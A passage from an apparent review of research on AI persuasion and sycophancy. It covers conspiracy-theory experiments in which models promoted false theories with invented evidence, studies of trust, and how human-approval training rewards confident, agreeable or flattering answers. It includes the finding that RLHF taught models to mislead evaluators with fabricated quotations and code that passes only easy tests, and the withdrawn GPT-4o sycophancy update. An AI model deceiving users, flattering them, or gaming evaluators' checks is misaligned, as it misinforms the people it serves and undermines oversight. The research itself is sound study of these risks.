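Some of the researchers behind the earlier experiments on conspiracy theories have since had models argue both sides to test whether truth has an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes. In three of the experiments, it was allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories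 false and only 2% true, so the model that argued against a theory was nearly always on the side of the truth.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one, and the sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 people and had similar results, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behavior after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

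Very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. This suggests that the misleading model convinced many people that the theory might be partly true, while the model arguing against the theory convinced fewer people but led more of them to abandon it. But part of the gap may come from the scale. The average starting belief was 55, so more people had room to fall 40 points than to rise 40.

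People also thought better of the model when it misled them. They rated its arguments stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so a model that argued for one partly agreed with them. The second experiment had similar results, but the paper is inconsistent about how general they are. Its analysis of all four experiments combined shows higher ratings for the model that argued against the theories.

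Costello and colleagues conclude that the persuasion depends on claims that look like facts, because people can't check them during a conversation. This fits the finding that false claims in dense political arguments persuaded people about as well as true ones.

People can still end up better informed if the model is usually on the right side. Suppose an assistant argues against false theories 95% of the time and for them 5% of the time. With the figures from the first experiment, average belief in them would change by

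0.95 × (−12.1) + 0.05 × 13.6 ≈ −10.8 points.

The effects would cancel out if the assistant argued against false theories about 53% of the time. True claims therefore had little or no advantage with listeners, and the truth would prevail on average in these conversations because the assistant usually supported it.

### When evidence is scarce

If true claims win through better evidence, they should do worse soon after an event, when little is known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first and 1,042 in the second, held conspiratorial views about the event. A conversation with a model that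 argued against their theory lowered their belief by about 7 points more than a conversation about something unrelated, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts.

Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump. The model relied less on facts and reasoning than it did when arguing against older theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, pointed people to credible sources, or asked them what evidence would support their suspicions.

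So a model can argue effectively for the truth without many facts, though the effects were smaller than in the experiments where people chose the theories themselves. No model argued for the theories this time, so we don't know whether the truth had an advantage. Someone promoting a conspiracy theory could also point out how little is known.

### Taking it back

After a model argued for a theory, participants learned that the model might have used false information. They then had a second conversation with GPT-4o, which read the transcript of the first and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, belief ended 3.2 points below that level. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft trails finished at 10%.

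A correction could work by making people suspicious of everything they had heard, which would also undo the effect of true arguments. The fourth experiment tested this by giving the same kind of follow-up to people whose model had argued against the theory, and their belief in it stayed low. The corrections therefore helped people tell true arguments from false ones.

The correction was given under nearly ideal conditions, though. It came within minutes, included an admission that the model might have misled participants, and addressed the specific claims each person had read. Costello and colleagues measured belief only at the end of the same session, so the effect may not last. It may also be weaker when a correction arrives weeks later or reaches someone who has already acted on the error.

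### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. They didn't preregister this experiment separately, so they call its results exploratory.

| | Free to invent evidence | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.55 points |
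| Fall in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 points | 10.98 points |
| False claims when arguing for it | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The instruction cut the misleading effect by almost two-thirds, while the small drop in the other direction was not significant. Part of the change came from the model not trying to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points.

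We can estimate how much this contributed. If x is the average rise in the conversations where the model did argue for the theory, then

0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

which gives x ≈ 7.8. Of the total drop of about 7 points, then, about 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from the model not making the case. The paper's discussion gives most of the credit to the model's failure to comply, but by this estimate the weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

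When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations where the model would have argued for either side, arguing for the theory was still about 3 points less effective than arguing against it, though the 95% interval only just excluded zero. This somewhat supports the idea that true claims have better evidence available, at least when the speaker can't invent evidence.

Accurate statements can also mislead, which the paper calls paltering. An assistant could correctly say that some governments release chemicals from aircraft to make rain, without mentioning that this has nothing to do with the trails behind airliners. Fact-checking one sentence at a time would miss much of this. In all three experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory made people believe it more, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

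### Four newer models

The fourth experiment assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The models had their normal safeguards, but their instructions again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
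| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people believed the theory less after talking to it. The other three models were at least as good at misleading people as GPT-4o had been. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily mislead people less, but GPT-5.2 shows that developers can build a capable model that rarely promotes false theories.

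Claude's claims were false about half as often as Grok's or Gemini's, but Claude had the largest misleading effect. The models differ in many ways, so the reason can't be determined from this comparison, but it is another sign that a model can persuade people of something false without making mostly false claims.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to post it. When the models argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the models argued for it, that share rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither rise was quite statistically significant, and showed no clear change with Gemini. Perhaps people worry about their reputation when they post, which they don't have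 to do when making a private decision such as whether to take a tablet.

### Learning whom to trust

All of these participants used their model only once. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps giving bad advice. In their four experiments, people first answered 30 questions on science, logic, probability and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They averaged about 49% correct, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers.

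In the first four conversations, a reliable adviser always argued for the right answer and an unreliable one always argued for the wrong answer. Three of the experiments had an adviser that was right half the time, and in the fourth experiment it replaced the unreliable one. In the fifth and last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often people adopted its answer. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5. In the third, some people got only a one-line hint that stated an answer without giving a reason.

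| Experiment | Participant's own answer | Reliable so far | Unreliable so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | Unsure | 95% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | Unsure | 90% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | Sure and right | 67% | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | Sure and right | 38% | 48% |
| 3, hints with feedback | Sure and right | 25% | 6% |
| 3, hints without feedback | Sure and right | 19% | 16% |

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model much more often than the unreliable one. Without this feedback, the model's reliability had no significant effect on how often they followed it, and the apparent preference for the unreliable model in the third experiment (48% against 38%) could easily be due to chance.

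Some people in the second experiment said that the unreliable model made more incorrect statements than the reliable one, yet they followed it just as often. In the first experiment, participants given feedback rated the unreliable model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and then still followed it 61% of the time. They were unsure of their own answers, so they may have felt they had nothing better to rely on.

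People did grow warier of Claude in the quiz with paid persuaders, but they already knew more of the answers, so they had a better chance of catching a false argument on their own.

### The cost of a good record

All the advice counted in the 67% and 21% figures was wrong, so they are not a clear success for feedback. In the last conversation of the third experiment, the model always argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt about 95% sure of. People who had received good advice from it four times, with feedback, gave up the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had received the same good advice without feedback. With roughly 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

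They had learned from feedback how reliable the adviser was, but they couldn't use it to determine whether the next claim was true. If a model is usually right, trusting it more is sensible and will improve most people's answers, but it also makes the occasional error more believable. A user who has checked an assistant's answers about headaches and found them all correct may be especially likely to believe its answer about naproxen, even if that answer is wrong.

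Trust in language models also seems to start high. In the fourth experiment, when the model disagreed with people in their first conversation, before it had any record, they accepted its answer 83% of the time. Jones and colleagues found little evidence that a good record raised this rate much further. They conclude that people mostly begin by trusting a model and lose that trust when they see it fail.

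### Where the truth did help

True claims had an advantage in some of these conversations, and it was larger when people were more confident in their own answers. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the model's record couldn't affect the comparison. They estimate that arguing for the truth made a model only about 1 percentage point more likely to succeed with people who were 50% confident in their answer, but about 17 points more likely with people who were 90% confident.

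Nearly all of this came from people who started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's estimated chance of persuading them of a wrong answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who started with the wrong answer, the chance of persuading them of the right one fell only from 83% to 77%. Confidence protected people mainly when they had the knowledge to justify it. But participants gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

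Explanations also affected whether true answers had an advantage. In the early conversations of the third experiment without feedback, people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. With one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 32%, so true answers had no advantage. An argument for a false answer may contain a flaw that a listener can find, while a bare answer gives her nothing to examine.

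One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. On which day is it half the size it will reach on day 10? The answer is day 9, but some models had to argue for day 5. They gave up 54% of the time, because anyone can check that a starter at half that size on day 5 would reach the full size on day 6.

Models abandoned 8% of false positions, mostly when the participant disagreed, but almost never gave up a true one. This helped the truth, since a model that concedes a false claim stops misleading people. But this protection may be temporary. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped some of the hardest positions to defend, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded even on the questions that remained.

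### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, everyone received feedback, and some people got their advice from another participant instead of GPT-5. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human. In the last conversation, people followed GPT-5 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to count as a difference. One possible reason is that many of the human advisers couldn't explain even the right answers convincingly.

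In the last conversation, humans succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood. That would make people about twice as good at telling true from false with a human adviser as with GPT-5 (a d′ of roughly 0.8 against 0.4), but the difference was not statistically significant.

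The human advisers seem to have had trouble persuading people of falsehoods largely because they didn't believe what they were arguing. When they had to argue against their own original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, which was not a significant difference. So a person who is honestly mistaken may persuade others nearly as well as one who is right. If the same holds for AI assistants, people will find it hard to catch an assistant's honest mistakes.

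### Flattery again

Jones and colleagues also looked at which tactics were associated with success when a model disagreed with someone. Flattery stood out, with the odds of success 1.83 times as high in conversations that included it, after adjusting for other tactics and how much the person resisted. If someone had an even chance of changing her answer without flattery, that would correspond to a chance of about 65% with it. Misleading statements were also associated with success, but appeals to authority were not.

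A model might flatter people because they have already started to agree. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the model's first message and controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. In this analysis, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success, and the odds of success were 2.49 times as high when the model used it. The researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so something else about these conversations could still explain the link. But the link fits the result of the multiple-choice quiz, in which people more often accepted wrong answers from a chatbot that praised their questions.

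### What listeners can use

The evidence so far points against Maynard's speculation that sophisticated thinkers may be especially vulnerable to AI. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, though describing oneself as an expert in the subject made no difference. In the conspiracy experiments, more educated people and frequent AI users were a little harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

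Prior knowledge is the most direct help in telling true claims from false ones, because it lets people judge the claim itself. But people who ask for advice tend to lack it. Prompt feedback can make up for some of this lack of knowledge when the assistant errs often.

The woman with the naproxen can be corrected even if she knows nothing beforehand, but someone has to know what the assistant told her, or at least what she believes as a result. A pharmacist who saw her buying more of both drugs could correct her.

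Limiting what an assistant may assert protects people without any effort from them. In the conspiracy experiments, it did so without making true arguments much less persuasive. But telling GPT-4o to be accurate worked because it could already tell many true claims from false ones. If an assistant's best estimate is, wrongly, that ibuprofen and naproxen are safe to take together, it will still say they are when instructed to say only what is accurate.

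## How training on human approval rewards these traits

Training shapes both an assistant's best estimate of what is true and how it states that estimate. Fine-tuning for warmth seems to cause some errors even when nobody rates the answers. Most developers also use preference training, which moves a model toward the answers that raters choose, so anything that sways raters, including a confident tone or a compliment, can change how the assistant answers.

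### From choices to scores

Suppose a developer uses the question about ibuprofen and naproxen in preference training. The model writes two replies. One says that the woman probably shouldn't combine the drugs, because both are NSAIDs, and suggests asking a pharmacist. The other is the confident "yes" with its neat explanation of which drug covers which hours. A rater reads both and picks one.

From many thousands of such choices, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices:

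P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. It predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time if A leads by 1 point and 88% of the time if A leads by 2. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Correctness affects the scores only to the extent that it affected those choices.

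The developer then optimises the assistant against the reward model, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the assistant from moving too far from where it started, since the scores mean little for text unlike anything the raters saw. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this process. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

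(old probability) × e^(βr),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If one answer leads another by 1 point and β is 1, training multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7.

### What a rater can see

A rater notices an answer's tone just by reading it. To judge whether the answer is right, she has to know the subject or look it up, which she may not have time to do.

Suppose she catches the error in the "yes" with probability d and then chooses the hedged, correct reply. If she misses the error, she chooses the assured reply 70% of the time. The wrong reply then wins with probability

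0.7(1 − d),

which is more than half whenever d is below about 0.29. The table shows what ideal training would do with such choices if the model had given the wrong reply 30% of the time beforehand.

| Chance of catching the error | Comparisons the wrong reply wins | Wrong replies after mild training (β = 1) | Wrong replies after strong training (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 42% | 68% |
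| About 29% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% | 19% | 6% |

Training with raters who catch only half of the errors would remove most of them, but an average catch rate can hide subjects on which raters catch none. Suppose half of the questions are on familiar subjects, where raters catch 80% of errors, and half are on unfamiliar ones, where they catch none. Mild training would cut the error rate to about 7% on the familiar subjects and raise it to 50% on the unfamiliar ones. The overall rate would fall from 30% to 28%, so the developer might think that training had helped a little. But nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors would be on subjects where raters can't catch them, and most users probably couldn't either.

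The example also assumes that the correct reply is the hedged one. A model can learn to give correct replies in a confident tone, and raters would prefer those to both replies in the example. If raters caught no errors and tone were unrelated to correctness, strong training would leave the error rate at 30% but make most replies sound confident. Raters' preference for a confident tone could therefore add errors, or it could just make the existing ones more believable.

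### What sways raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in models' answers and another group to score the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

They then told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own careful checks. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors in general, but more when the answer was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. In the example above, d would be lower for the assured reply. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, but crowdworkers thought they contained more.

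Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raised the scores, because good answers may sound more assertive anyway. But Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality.

Raters also favor agreement, though not strongly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer crowdworkers chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood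 by more than about 6 percentage points.

The best-known evidence that people reward length and formatting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. In 2024 its operators began to publish rankings that adjust for style. They added length, headings, lists and bold type to the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns votes into rankings, so that a model no longer gained from these features alone. Length had the largest effect, and some models changed rank. The adjustment may go too far, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more information.

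More recent work suggests that how much raters prefer agreement depends heavily on who they are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Part of the gap came from cases where the user was right and the model should have agreed. But when users made mistaken moral or personal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

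### How a mild preference grows

Even a mild preference among raters can matter, because training can greatly amplify it. In the table above, the wrong reply won 63% of comparisons, and strong training raised its share from 30% to 68%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models then scored the replies. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers also sampled several ordinary replies and kept the one with the highest score, a simple form of optimisation. As they sampled more replies, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the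 rest.

Optimisation made models more likely to agree with mistakes on a large minority of questions and less likely to on the majority. It has little effect when a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, because training has few other answers to reinforce.

We can't predict the direction just by counting how often raters prefer agreement, because the reward depends on log-odds. Suppose an agreeing reply beats a correction 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 2% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are

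0.9 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −0.21,

so corrections get the higher reward on average, although raters lean toward agreement in most pairs. A few errors that nearly every rater rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for a pleasant answer.

Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 similarly rewarded both truth and agreement. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared the scores of corrections with those of persuasive replies that agreed with the misconception. A bare correction scored lower 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The agreeing replies were unusually strong because each was the best of 4,096 attempts, so an ordinary one would probably have beaten the correction less often. The reward model also reduced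 some kinds of sycophancy, but less than a scorer that always scored truthful replies higher would have.

### Training that made errors convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to spot. The study used small models that are now old and gave them two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program.

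Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, produced before and after RLHF. For reading, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per question and could write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The models got almost no better at either task, but evaluators approved their answers more often.

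| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, all answers | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 pp | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 pp | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 14.3 pp | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People usually quote the rises of 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 for programming. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so they measure how convincing the errors were, not how many there were.

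The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they hadn't become careless. The reading model had learned to invent more plausible quotations and to argue consistently for one answer. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try.

However, the reading experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. Training therefore couldn't reward correct answers, and the only way to score higher was to argue more persuasively. The original team replied that the limited information was deliberate,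 because human evaluators often have to judge without all the facts.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passages, used the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. This time, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance.

They repeated only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, so we don't know whether the remaining errors had become more convincing. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. This flaw is smaller, but it may have affected the results.

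The evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers. But the result on the reading task applies mainly to cases where the reward model can't check an answer and the assistant can't work it out. If the question is about a story, a developer can easily avoid this by supplying the whole text. It is harder to avoid when a user doesn't mention an old stomach ulcer and the rater has no way to know about it.

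### Where agreement begins

If sycophancy came only from raters' preference for agreement, models would not show it before preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families, at stages from pretraining to release, and found two habits with different origins.

One such trait is deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model already did this, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. That makes some sense, since an expert's opinion is some evidence. The father who says antibiotics will kill his son's flu could trigger this deference even in a model never trained on human ratings.

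The other habit is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers after being told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version trained as an assistant yielded more often than its pretrained model. Even when they had strongly favored the right answer, the released models abandoned it between 6% and 52% of the time. Fine-tuning on example conversations was enough to produce this habit. Preference training then strengthened it in the OLMo 2 family and weakened it in the Tülu 3 family.

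Training as an assistant also made the models much more confident in their answers but only slightly more accurate on most tests. A more confident model changes its answer less often when the question contains a wrong suggestion. This looks like resistance to flattery, but the model would hold on to its own mistakes just as firmly.

Preference training can also increase sycophancy when nobody has rewarded it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers trained it directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. When the researchers challenged the model's answers to questions it could answer correctly, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before this training and 32% after.

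For about half of the training pairs, the developers treated the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

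Hardly any of the pairs showed a user correcting the model, and none showed the model caving in. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs barely reduced the habit, so it seems to have come from small differences spread across the whole dataset.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger assistants may behave differently. But the results suggest that raters' vanity or kindness doesn't explain all sycophancy. A developer could remove every flattering answer from the preference data and still end up with an assistant that backs down too easily.

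### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

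OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI didn't publish an experiment isolating the ratings reward, so we can't tell how much of the problem that reward caused.

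OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to maximize.

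A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question, which may make it a worse guide than a stranger's rating. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favor agreement partly because they share the user's mistake, and that this should be most common when the user is the rater. They haven't tested the idea. But the woman with the naproxen would be rating an answer she had hoped for, on a subject she asked about because she didn't know it.

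OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice has visible results, such as a program that crashes the next day. It would help less with a drug combination that slowly damages a user's kidneys, since the user may stay satisfied for months.

OpenAI also thought that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with and without a short profile of the user just before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The rise was 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The profiles were synthetic, so real memories may have smaller effects. Still, a developer who fixed the problems with the ratings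 would also have to check how the assistant uses personal details.

### Better raters and checkable answers

One possible remedy is for developers to find better raters. They wouldn't need perfect ones, because in the example of the two replies, training reduces errors once raters catch about three in ten. Some improvements are also easy to make. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the conversations that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, it chose truthful replies more often.

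Raters have to catch errors in each subject, not just on average. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Pharmacists would do better on drug questions, but a developer can't hire an expert for every subject people ask about. As assistants improve, their remaining errors will tend to be the ones raters find hardest to catch.

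AI raters are cheaper than human raters and can look things up, but the instructions they follow can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained a small Llama model on each guide and another on a guide for the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% for models trained on the original guides and 36.9% for those trained on the opposites, and it was higher with the original guide for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random had mixed effects.

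When a program checks the answer, as it can in mathematics and code, a persuasive manner doesn't increase the reward. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which made the models more accurate and far less likely to mislead evaluators when they were wrong. The check has to be thorough, though. Their ordinary programming reward was also automatic, but it used only the two easiest tests, which the model learned to pass without solving the problem.

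If a model aims to produce whatever it believes its grader rewards, a stricter grader may also leave that aim unchanged. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) propose testing for this aim by training a model to believe that its grader wants one thing and its users another, then checking which one its behavior follows. Without that contrast, a model might adopt a style it believes its grader rewards because it has inferred that users want it too.

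Training on checkable answers doesn't necessarily correct habits that the checks don't test. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 gave up correct answers about as often after its last stage of training, which used checkable rewards, as before it. A reward for solving a problem doesn't cover how the model should respond when a user wrongly objects to the solution. A developer could add such objections to the training problems, since the right answer is known.

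Much everyday advice has no such answer to check against. Medical exams do have answer keys, and a model could learn from them that people shouldn't combine ibuprofen and naproxen. But an exam question states the facts that the answer depends on, while a user may not mention her ulcer. The best reply might then be to ask whether she has one, and rewarding the assistant for choosing the right option wouldn't teach it to do that.

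## Whether training can separate the benefit from the harm

Decoupling means training a model so that a trait keeps its benefit without adding errors or making them more believable. A decoupled assistant would sound sure when it had reason to, and it would tell the woman kindly that she shouldn't combine the two drugs. Researchers have tried to decouple each of the four traits, but they have mostly tested the model without measuring its effect on readers.

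### What would count as success

Training a model's confidence succeeds if people still act on its firm answers when they are right, they reject more of its wrong answers, and the model makes no more errors than before. Training a model to be warm succeeds if people still feel understood, and the model gets as many facts right as before and doesn't agree with more of their mistakes. Clear writing should help readers follow a sound argument and find the flaw in a bad one more quickly. An engaging assistant should hold people's attention without adding false claims to its answers.

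A test of the model alone can show whether its accuracy has changed and whether its stated confidence matches that accuracy, but not whether people read its answers differently. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, readers were better at judging which of the model's answers were right when the wording matched its internal confidence, but their own answers didn't improve. A lower calibration error is therefore an improvement in the model, but it doesn't establish that users are any safer.

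### Paying a model to admit doubt

When developers train a model to reason with reinforcement learning, they usually give it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.7 whether it says it is 70% sure or 100% sure. Saying "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence:

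reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the rewards are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

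In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A scoring rule is "proper" if an honest probability gets the best expected score, but a proper rule isn't enough by itself. If the Brier penalty were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding a one-point bonus for correctness fixes this with the Brier score but not with every proper rule. With the logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would still score better, because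 it earns zero.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) includes a derivation that helps interpret Damani and colleagues' reward. Suppose one user wants an answer only if it is at least 60% likely to be right, while another wants at least 95%. For a user whose threshold is t, a right answer is worth 1 − t, a wrong one is worth −t, and no answer is worth zero. Averaging this value over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives exactly half of the reward.

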